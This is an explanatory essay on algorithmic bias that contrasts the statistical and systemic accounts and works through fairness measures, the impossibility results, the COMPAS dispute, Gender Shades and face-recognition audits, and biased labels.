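# Statistical and systemic accounts of algorithmic bias, and what each implies for fairness interventions

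## Two meanings of "biased algorithm"

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to give some social groups worse or less accurate results than others. Researchers have looked for it in software that grades loan applicants, estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again, or sorts job applications, and more recently in programs that generate text and images. In her entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane uses the term broadly, to cover results that are prejudicial or unjust as well as those that are merely inaccurate, and faults at any stage from framing the problem to using the finished product.

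People who call an algorithm biased disagree about where the fault lies. On the statistical account, algorithmic bias is an error in the data, the labels or the model, which the system's builders can find and correct there. On the systemic account, it comes mainly from unjust social structures and from the institutions that use the algorithm, so using an error-free model can still wrong people. Supporters of the statistical account will want better data, while supporters of the systemic account may doubt that better data would help much. Both groups use the word "biased", so they often misunderstand each other.

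### From past cases to a decision

Most of the systems in this debate make predictions. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay. The lender's files on past borrowers record facts from the time of the application (income, job, earlier debts) and a later outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted", which is called the label. Training a model means searching for a formula that turns the facts into a score that matches the labels as closely as possible across all the past files. If borrowers with steady jobs repaid more often, a steady job will raise an applicant's score. Nobody has to write that rule down or believe it, because the search picks up whatever patterns the files contain, including ones nobody would defend.

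The formula gives each new applicant a score, which the lender reads as the probability of repayment. To turn the score into a decision, the lender chooses a threshold, say 70%, and approves the people above it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of the field's definitions, presents this single threshold as the default idea of fairness, because it treats people with the same score the same way. It is also the most profitable rule, provided that the score is a good estimate and that every repaid loan brings the same gain and every default the same loss, whoever the borrower is. Often a person also has a say in the outcome. A loan officer can overrule the score, and a judge reads a risk score alongside the rest of the file.

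Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts discrimination based on them. Leaving them out of the files helps less than one might hope, because other facts in the files tend to correlate with them. With enough of these facts, a model can come close to reconstructing the missing attribute. A postcode, for instance, can be a proxy for race, which means it is a measured variable that stands in for race.

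### Statistical bias and societal bias

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two things researchers may mean when they call data "biased". One is statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is. It can come from sampling. A lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so it has no repayment data for the applicants it turned away, and a model trained on the others has to extrapolate to people unlike them. Statistical bias can also come from measurement, when the records are wrong more often for one group than for another. Some credit files include only repayments to formal banks, so they understate how reliable members of immigrant communities are, because these communities, at least historically, did more of their borrowing and repaying informally.

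Data can be representative and accurate and still carry societal bias, if they record social arrangements that a decision-maker would object to building into a policy. Arrest records show how this differs from statistical bias. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrests overstate that group's share of crime. This is statistical bias, though it has a social cause. If crime could be measured perfectly, the mismatch would disappear and the data would be free of statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues hold that the data would still be biased in a moral sense, because crime rates themselves reflect objectionable social structures, including which acts the law defines as crimes.

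The two complaints require different evidence. To establish statistical bias, one compares the data with the world, and in principle a better survey settles the matter. To establish societal bias, one must also judge which features of the world are unjust, so two people can agree on every figure in a dataset and still disagree about whether it is biased in this second sense. Philosophers study the wider phenomenon as structural injustice, in which many institutions working normally produce unjust disadvantage, often without a single wrongdoer. The prospects for a fix also differ. Mitchell and colleagues think that societal bias may require changes in how people collect data, and that it may have no technical solution at all.

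### Where else bias can enter

The idea that computer systems can take on bias from their surroundings predates the current wave of machine learning. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias arises only in the context of use. For example, a score that a bank built for car loans could go badly wrong if a landlord used it to choose tenants, even if nobody had changed the data or the code.

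*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) later divided bias into three categories. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency that develops technical standards. One category is systemic bias, which results from institutional procedures and practices that favour some groups and disadvantage others. It can arise without conscious prejudice when a majority simply follows existing rules. Another is statistical and computational bias, which stems from systematic error, as when a sample does not represent the population or data processing distorts the result. Random error is different because it balances out on average.

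NIST's remaining category is human bias, the systematic errors in thinking that come from mental shortcuts everyone uses. It can occur when a team decides which data to collect and when an official reads the output. One of the report's examples is automation complacency, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Schwartz and colleagues warn that awareness does little to prevent human bias, since people mostly do not notice these shortcuts as they use them. The category is useful because dividing bias in data into statistical and societal kinds would miss such cases. Even if the data were accurate and the society just, a loan officer could overrule low scores only for applicants who remind him of himself.

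These schemes overlap. Preexisting, systemic and societal bias are similar, as are technical and statistical bias. But Mitchell and colleagues are describing data, whereas "systemic" in the NIST report also covers how an institution commissions and uses a model. Schwartz and colleagues criticized efforts against bias for concentrating on datasets and algorithms and overlooking human and institutional sources. Their guidance was voluntary, and the politics around it have changed. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from a related document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and a revision is in progress.

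### A loan gap with two sources

A single number can reflect both kinds of bias. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for the same loan. If the lender approved them all, 800 applicants from A and 600 from B would repay. The lender's records correctly show 800 good payers in A but only 500 in B, because the other 100 repaid their earlier debts to relatives, shopkeepers or savings clubs, and no bank recorded those repayments.

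A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. The true base rates here are 80% and 60%, and the recorded ones are 80% and 50%. So of the 30-point gap in the records, 20 points are real and 10 are measurement error.

The 10 points are statistical bias. A model trained on these records will underrate group B. Testing the model against the same records will not reveal this, because the missing repayments distort the test as well as the scores, so someone has to find those repayments. The 20 points may be societal bias, if members of B have less savings because employers passed them over for decades. Accurate records would still show that gap. But the B applicants may just be younger, and repayment figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

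Suppose the lender corrects the records and trains a new model that sorts applicants into a high band, where 90% repay, and a low band, where 40% repay. The lender approves everyone in the high band and refuses everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| In the high band | 800, of whom 720 would repay | 400, of whom 360 would repay |
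| In the low band | 200, of whom 80 would repay | 600, of whom 240 would repay |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Good payers who get the loan | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Defaulters who get the loan | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

### Is the corrected model fair?

That depends on the measure. One measure is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The new model is calibrated because, in both groups, 90% of people in the high band repay and 40% of people in the low band do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration is attractive because without it a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

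Error-rate parity holds when false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups. In this example, a false negative is a good payer whom the lender refuses, and a false positive is a defaulter whom it approves. The model meets neither condition. It refuses 40% of B's good payers but only 10% of A's, and it approves A's defaulters four times as often as B's. Mitchell and colleagues associate this measure with the people subject to the decisions. For a woman in group B who would have repaid, a calibrated score does little to make up for being four times as likely to be wrongly refused as a good payer in A.

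Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. With approvals at 80% and 40%, the model is far from meeting it. The measure ignores who would repay, which can seem perverse for a lender, but Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons for wanting it anyway. A person might suspect that the recorded differences between groups are really measurement error, or might accept the label as accurate but consider the link between group and outcome unfair in itself. The first reason corresponds to statistical bias and the second to societal bias. Once the lender has found the missing repayments, only the second supports demographic parity in the example, and it must justify closing the whole remaining gap of 20 points.

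### Why a better score does not settle it

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no model can pass every test unless the base rates are equal in both groups or the prediction is perfect. They required calibration within each group and a version of error-rate parity for scores, in which the average score must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not.

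A few lines of algebra show why. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will repay. Write p for the group's base rate, y for the average score of its good payers and x for the average score of its defaulters. Then

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every defaulter scores 0 and every good payer scores 1 (x = 0 and y = 1). In the loan example, good payers average 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B, while defaulters average 0.60 in A and 0.45 in B. For A, 0.60 / (1 − 0.85) = 4, which is the ratio of its 800 good payers to its 200 defaulters. For B, 0.45 / (1 − 0.70) = 1.5, which is the ratio of 600 to 400.

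Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a closely related result for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people with a positive prediction who turn out to have the outcome; for the lender it is the share of approved borrowers who repay. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

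If PPV is equal across groups but p differs, the two error rates cannot both match except in extreme cases, such as a PPV of 100%. For example, if the lender approved 90% of B's good payers, as it does for A, it would need to approve 180 more of them. These are all in the low band, where only 40% of borrowers repay and the score does not separate them from defaulters, so the lender would also have to approve about 270 defaulters. B's false positive rate would rise from 10% to almost 78%, far above A's 40%, and only 64% of B's approved borrowers would repay.

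The theorem is not about computers. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts, and a near miss on all the conditions is possible only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Nor does it tell anyone which measure to give up. What it does show is that the conflict starts from unequal base rates, and this is where the two meanings of bias come back in. Where bad records inflate the gap, better records will ease the conflict. In the loan example they take it from 30 points to 20, and there it stays. (Whether the lender should do anything about the other 20 is a separate question.)

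### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts and prisons. The scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, called the software biased against Black people. The scores could affect sentencing. In one Wisconsin case, a judge who had seen the scores rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison, which he later reduced to 18 months.

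The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest had been scored as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had received a low score. The outcome predicted in court is a bad one, so the error that harms the person scored is a false positive.

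Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company relied on predictive parity, a relative of calibration that compares PPV across groups. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the Black defendants rated higher risk had a new arrest, as did 59% of the white ones. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the tool, though they said they were not advocating for COMPAS. In their analysis, the share of defendants with a new arrest rose with the score in both groups: 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low category, 53% and 56% in the medium, and 73% and 75% in the high. The difference in overall rates, they wrote, reflects "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". They also warned that courts without such tools may well be more biased,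 and that a botched accusation could end a reform that would help minorities most.

The theorem implies that both sides had a point. Chouldechova put the base rates in ProPublica's data at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with PPV nearly equal, the error rates had to differ between the groups. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics proposed, leaves a large imbalance. She also calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level at equal PPV would have required the tool to rate as low risk about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

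Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mishandled the cut-off on screening dates, which raised the overall two-year recidivism rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates of 51% and 39% come from the same data and are probably too high as well. The mistake also changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

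The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* says the controversy jump-started the field and led many people to assume that fairness must come down to some formula. Philosophers have since argued over which formula, if any. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires. Lily Hu replied in 2025 that, unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for Black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people, so it does not mean the same thing for everyone. Hu and Ben Green had already objected in 2018 to concluding that fairness is impossible because statistical measures conflict.

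All the measures use arrests as a stand-in for the crimes COMPAS predicts. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people without a new arrest may have offended again. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, part of the 12-point gap in base rates is measurement error, like the unrecorded repayments in the loan example. That example stipulated how much of the gap was error and how much was real, but the Broward County arrest records cannot show this.

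## The statistical account: errors in data, labels and models

Supporters of the statistical account see the doubt about the Broward County arrests as a gap in the evidence. In their view, each group reoffended at some true rate, and better evidence could show whether the arrest records match it.

Supporters of the statistical account see bias as systematic error. In lending, for example, a good score equals the share of applicants with the same recorded facts who would repay. If the scores for one group are too low on average, the model is biased against that group, much as a thermometer can read two degrees cold. On this view, an investigator can measure the gap, find the step in building the model that caused it, and correct that step.

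The statistical account has a practical advantage, because people who disagree about justice can still agree that a score is wrong. Lenders also have a motive to fix a model that underrates good borrowers, because it loses them business. But the account limits what counts as bias. Under this account, a gap in approval rates that remains once the scores are right reflects a difference in the world, which supporters would leave to schools or housing policy rather than the lender's software.

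### Samples that leave people out

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on where bias can occur in a computer system, gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected jolts during car rides and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. The app was meant to make the allocation fairer, but smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so poor neighbourhoods sent in fewer reports. Even if every report was accurate, the map of damaged roads could still be wrong. This is sampling bias, and the obvious fix is to add observations from the places the sample missed.

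A model trained on a sample that mirrors the population may still be less reliable for a small group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between requiring data to match the population and requiring enough examples of each group for the model to be equally reliable for everyone. If a group makes up 2% of a country, a representative sample of 1,000 people contains about 20 of its members, probably too few to learn much from. A developer who wants equal accuracy has to oversample the group, and then the data no longer match the country's population.

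### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) looked for errors of this kind in three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were a poor way to find such errors. One standard set of celebrity photographs was, by one estimate, 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and the developers of a system that scored 97.35% on it had not broken that figure down by race or sex.

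So they built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They ran the programs in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

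| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, and a buyer who saw only these figures would not have known about the gap.

Photo quality might have explained the result, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. There Microsoft's program made no errors on men or on lighter women, but its error rate on darker women was 23.8%. (Only about 27 of the 437 were lighter women, so that particular zero means less than it seems to.)

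The cause of the gap is harder to establish than the gap itself, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the data contained too few people like those the programs misclassified. They warned that skin colour might not fully explain the errors, since it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were also rare in the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers traced errors on women's faces to make-up. The training photographs were full of celebrities, so the programs learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female. That rule works less well for women who are not celebrities, and adding more photographs of actresses would not have corrected it.

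Raji and Buolamwini found in a 2019 follow-up that the audited vendors had since updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, as of May 2026, disparities and average errors were also falling among the latest programs that estimate a person's age from their face.

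### Face recognition today

Error rates have been harder to equalize across demographic groups in face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST found that the rate of false positives, in which a program matches photographs of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of one person, often varied by less than a factor of 3. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities persist in NIST's latest results.

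NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks these tests, gives different causes for the two errors. Poor photography, such as underexposing dark skin, raises false negatives. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good, and one possible reason is that the training images included too few people from some groups. Better photography would therefore reduce false negatives, and better training data might reduce false positives. Supporters of the statistical account hope to find specific, fixable causes like these.

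The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. When the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the police's usual setting, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). But at a less strict setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

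Some of this bias had a known remedy. The police were running version 5.5 of a product that had reached version 5.9, Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the vendor said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. Police chiefs had also tried requiring a closer match before the software returned a name. This reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, and planned to test it in police work in early 2026.

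### Outcomes that nobody saw

In face analysis, someone can check the correct answer by finding out who is in the picture. But a court predicting who will offend while on bail can learn only from defendants whom judges released, just as a lender can learn only from applicants it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects employers and universities.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the usual ways around this problem. A statistician can assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice had nothing to do with their risk, and so use outcomes for released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. But judges see things that aren't recorded, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Judges may also never have released some kinds of defendant, which leaves no outcome data for them. The statistician can then extrapolate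 from other kinds of defendant, or trust the judges and assume that everyone of this kind would have committed a crime if released. Mitchell and colleagues consider such assumptions convenient but unlikely to hold.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced judges or managers can favour the very group they disfavoured. The common belief that such a model will share their prejudice, known as "bias in, bias out", is often false.

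Their main example is police searches. An officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband from everything he can see, including behaviour that nobody records. He searches a white pedestrian if the chance is at least c, a threshold that reflects the cost of a search. For Black pedestrians the threshold is only c − τ, where τ measures his prejudice. Take Black pedestrians with the same recorded facts, and write μ for the true share of them who carry contraband. Let U be the amount by which the officer's fuller estimate for one of them lies above or below μ. Then, among those he searches,

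share with contraband = μ + average of U over people with U ≥ c − τ − μ.

As the officer's prejudice τ rises, the cut-off on the right falls. He then also searches people who look less suspicious, so the average of U among those he searches falls. A model trained on his searches will therefore rate Black pedestrians as less risky when he is more prejudiced. If he is so prejudiced that he searches every Black pedestrian, his searches are a representative sample of them, and the model learns the true share μ.

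### One prejudice, three labels

The result also holds where prejudice means choosing fewer people, as in hiring. In an invented example, 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, have identical CVs. Half of each group does well in the interview, which nobody records, and 80% of these people would be good at the job. Of the other half, 40% would be. The manager hires any A applicant with at least a 40% chance of success but demands 60% from B applicants. So he hires all 100 from A and only the 50 best from B. What a model learns from his records depends on the label:

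| What the model predicts | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, if everyone had been hired | 60% | 60% |
| Success, among people he hired | 60% | 80% |
| Whether he hired the person | 100% | 50% |
| Success, counting everyone he rejected as a failure | 60% | 40% |

A model that predicts success among the people hired will favour group B. The B employees had to clear a higher bar to be hired, and the model, which uses only CVs, attributes their success to their CVs. In the last two rows, the prejudice is part of the label itself, so the model reproduces it. Rambachan and Roth proved the general version of each row's result. They note that developers of hiring software often use past hiring decisions as the label, and that filling in missing outcomes with zeros is common in some medical applications.

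They illustrated the theory with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as information unavailable to the model, and selectively deleted searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As simulated prejudice rose, a model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. Because the prejudice was simulated, the exercise cannot show how New York's officers behaved.

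Rambachan and Roth do not call the reversed model fair. In the hiring table, a figure of 80% for group B is as wrong as one of 40%. The theorem holds only if the decision-maker knows something that the files omit and the outcome is recorded without bias, so it does not cover cases where officers plant evidence. If the model is not allowed to use race, and the other facts do not reveal it, the effect can go in either direction. A manager who deliberately favoured a group may likewise leave data that lead a model to underrate it.

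Pursuing profit may not lead firms to the better label. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a firm's success with each type of model. The firm does better with bias reversal only up to a certain level of prejudice in its records. Beyond that level, it does better with the model that inherits the prejudice.

### Labels that err more for one group

The unrecorded repayments in the loan example are differential measurement error, and arrest records can have the same fault. Suppose that 40% of the defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The arrest records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model that learned these rates would be perfectly calibrated against arrests in both groups.

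The same thing can happen outside policing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical employer who wants reliable staff and judges reliability by references. If earlier bosses saw women as unreliable for absences they overlooked in men, the references understate how reliable the women are, and a model trained on those references will too. A widely used health-care algorithm had a related flaw because it used past medical costs to measure illness.

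More data of the same kind will not help here, because the added labels will have the same bias. The builder has to find a label with less error. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson and others have objected to arrest records in risk assessment for this reason. One proposed substitute is to count only arrests for violent crime, where researchers think police practice distorts the figures less. That improves the measurement, but the model then predicts something narrower than crime in general.

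### Models that serve the majority

Even with a good sample and accurate labels, a model can fail a small group because training usually looks for the formula with the best average accuracy. Suppose a lender has files on 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and is choosing between two formulas. One is correct for 90% of A and 60% of B. The other is correct for 86% of each group. Choosing by average accuracy favors the first formula, which is correct for 87% of people overall rather than 86%, even though it is 26 percentage points less accurate for group B.

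Stinson argues that maximizing average accuracy is a choice that researchers tend to take for granted. It suits populations that cluster around a single middle better than those with several clusters or long tails. Her simplest example is k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by placing a centre in each and keeping the total distance from points to centres small. When a dataset contains a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, k-means with two centres can place both centres inside the large group and treat the small one as outliers. Ghadiri and colleagues showed this with artificial data in 2021. When they changed the quantity that the method minimizes, each group got its own cluster.

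Recommendation systems have a version of the problem. Many of them suggest films or songs that similar users liked, so they never suggest a new release, which nobody has rated. Popular items collect more ratings, so the systems suggest them even more often, sometimes beyond what users' own tastes would justify. Stinson points to demonstrations that such systems can produce results more biased than their input data.

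### Is the fault in the data or the algorithm?

Computer scientists have argued over whether this last mechanism should be called bias. In June 2020, a picture circulated on Twitter showing that a program for sharpening photographs had turned a blurred but recognizable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the program had learned from mostly white faces and, if trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, replied that bias in datasets does not account for all the harms of machine learning.

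LeCun was probably right that the same program, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. But that program would have the same flaw and would misrepresent different people. A blurred face is compatible with many sharp ones, and a program that must pick one will tend to pick a kind that was common in its training data.

In cases like this, the choice between blaming data and blaming the algorithm may matter less than the tone of the exchange suggested. The lender with 900 A files and 100 B files could change the data by collecting 800 more B files, or change the algorithm by counting every mistake about a B applicant nine times. Either way, the formula that is right about 86% of both groups now scores higher than the alternative, 86% against 75%.

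Stinson's better evidence comes from cases that no reasonable change to the data could fix. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was already complete and correct, so better data would not have helped these pupils.

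The British school-leaving grades of 2020 are a more serious case. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, officials used a model to adjust teachers' proposed grades in line with each school's past results. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, the model could not give one, however good the pupil's own record. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Some pupils dropped from the top grade to a C and lost their university places, and protesters chanted the slogan that became Stinson's title. No school's results were missing from the data. Stinson blames the model for tying individual pupils too tightly to their school's history.

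A defender of LeCun could reply that alphabetical order is not itself biased, and that the school boards were at fault for rationing teachers by it. Stinson answers partly by defining an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, so the same rules can be fair for queues at a conference desk and unfair for handing out something scarce. This definition seems reasonable, though LeCun is free to use the word differently. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is to blame for it, and confusing the two may have made the 2020 dispute more heated. An algorithm can be biased without its designer being prejudiced, and people who choose a biased dataset may still be to blame for the bias.

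### Hedden's coins

A model may still fail most of the statistical tests for fairness after a team has repaired every error of these kinds. Brian Hedden's argument for calibration starts from a model that no one could improve.

In Hedden's example, each person holds a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence about each person, and Hedden considers it plainly fair.

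Now put 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. On average the flips come out like this:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
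| Predictions of heads that come true (PPV) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads (false positives) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails (false negatives) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, predictive parity and error-rate parity. Hedden considers it fair anyway, so he concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. The failures arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict. They do not come from the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, since the base rates are equal.

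Calibration holds in both rooms, since 75% of the people with a score of 75% get heads, and likewise for every other score. The example therefore doesn't rule out calibration as a necessary condition for fairness, but it doesn't show that calibration is necessary either. Hedden thinks it is necessary for a separate reason, which is that without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Calibration is not sufficient for fairness, however. In the corrected loan records, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. A lender that gave every A applicant a score of 80% and every B applicant a score of 60% would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 70% it would approve all of A and none of B.

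In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion about models in general. Where the facts or outcomes are distributed differently across groups, even the best possible predictor will usually perform better for some groups than for others. A gap in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model. They add that when the data come from a biased selection of people, fairness tests on those data may be invalid unless the tester knows how the selection worked. So a supporter of the statistical account cannot infer bias from a table of error rates alone, such as the one for COMPAS.

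### Replies to Hedden

Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated by race will be miscalibrated for some other grouping. Suppose a court gives 100 Black and 100 white defendants a score of 50%, and half of each group is later rearrested. The score is calibrated by race. But if 70% of the younger defendants and 30% of the older ones were rearrested, the score was too low for the younger defendants and too high for the older ones. This problem doesn't appear in Hedden's coin example because a label that gives a coin's true chance is right for every possible grouping made before the flip.

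Benjamin Eva, another philosopher who ties fairness to accuracy, accepts that a score will not be calibrated for all possible groups. He thinks people are likely to care only about socially significant ones, such as those defined by race or sex. This restriction is sensible, but someone then has to say which groups matter and why. The coin example doesn't show which ones do, because nothing important depends on which room a person is in.

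Defenders of error rates tend to start from that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness means caring equally about each group. They treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence, though not proof, that someone cares less about one group. In the coin game the ratios are 3 to 1 in room A and 4 to 4 in room B. An advocate of this view can accept that the algorithm is fair because the innocent explanation is easy to see, which is seldom true of a court or a bank. Deborah Hellman also calls unequal ratios only suggestive of unfairness. Robert Long would look instead at the harm the errors do. If bail set too high harms poor defendants more than rich ones, he thinks the threshold should differ between them.

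Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. The coin example does not count against this principle, because nobody can improve on the coin labels. But lenders may be able to improve on credit files. Often the members of a poor group who would repay look on paper just like those who would not, a problem that another philosopher, Grant, calls evidentiary unfairness. They are like the people in room B, whose coin tosses are hard to predict. A lender might be able to tell them apart by asking for records of rent or informal loans, and on Lazar and Stone's view it acts unfairly if it could do so at reasonable cost and does not.

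## The systemic account: accurate data about an unjust society

Suppose the lender does ask for the rent records, traces every informal loan and ends up with scores that are as accurate as possible. Members of group B will still get fewer loans, because fewer of them would repay. On the statistical account, there is nothing left to correct. But if the B applicants have less savings because employers passed them over for decades, supporters of the systemic account think there is still a moral complaint, though they disagree among themselves about what it is.

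### Injustice without a wrongdoer

Many systemic accounts build on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice. By her definition, structural injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people wide opportunities. Her example, which Lin and Chen retell in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), is Sandy, a fictional mother who becomes homeless. Sandy cannot afford the rent and deposit on a home that suits her children and is within reach of her job. No landlord mistreats her, no law bars her from renting, and everyone she deals with may be acting permissibly. Young still calls her situation unjust, because the cost of housing, the location of transport and the supply of jobs together leave people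 in Sandy's position exposed to homelessness.

Lin and Chen apply this to algorithms. They define AI bias as a form of structural injustice, in which AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse, leaving some groups with undeserved burdens and others with unearned benefits. On this definition, bias can arise before anyone collects data. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a genetic disease of similar severity that mostly affects Black people. Developers also need digital health records, which are scarcer in poor countries. A company might therefore build an excellent diagnostic tool for one disease and nothing for the other, and the tool would still pass a test for error-rate parity.

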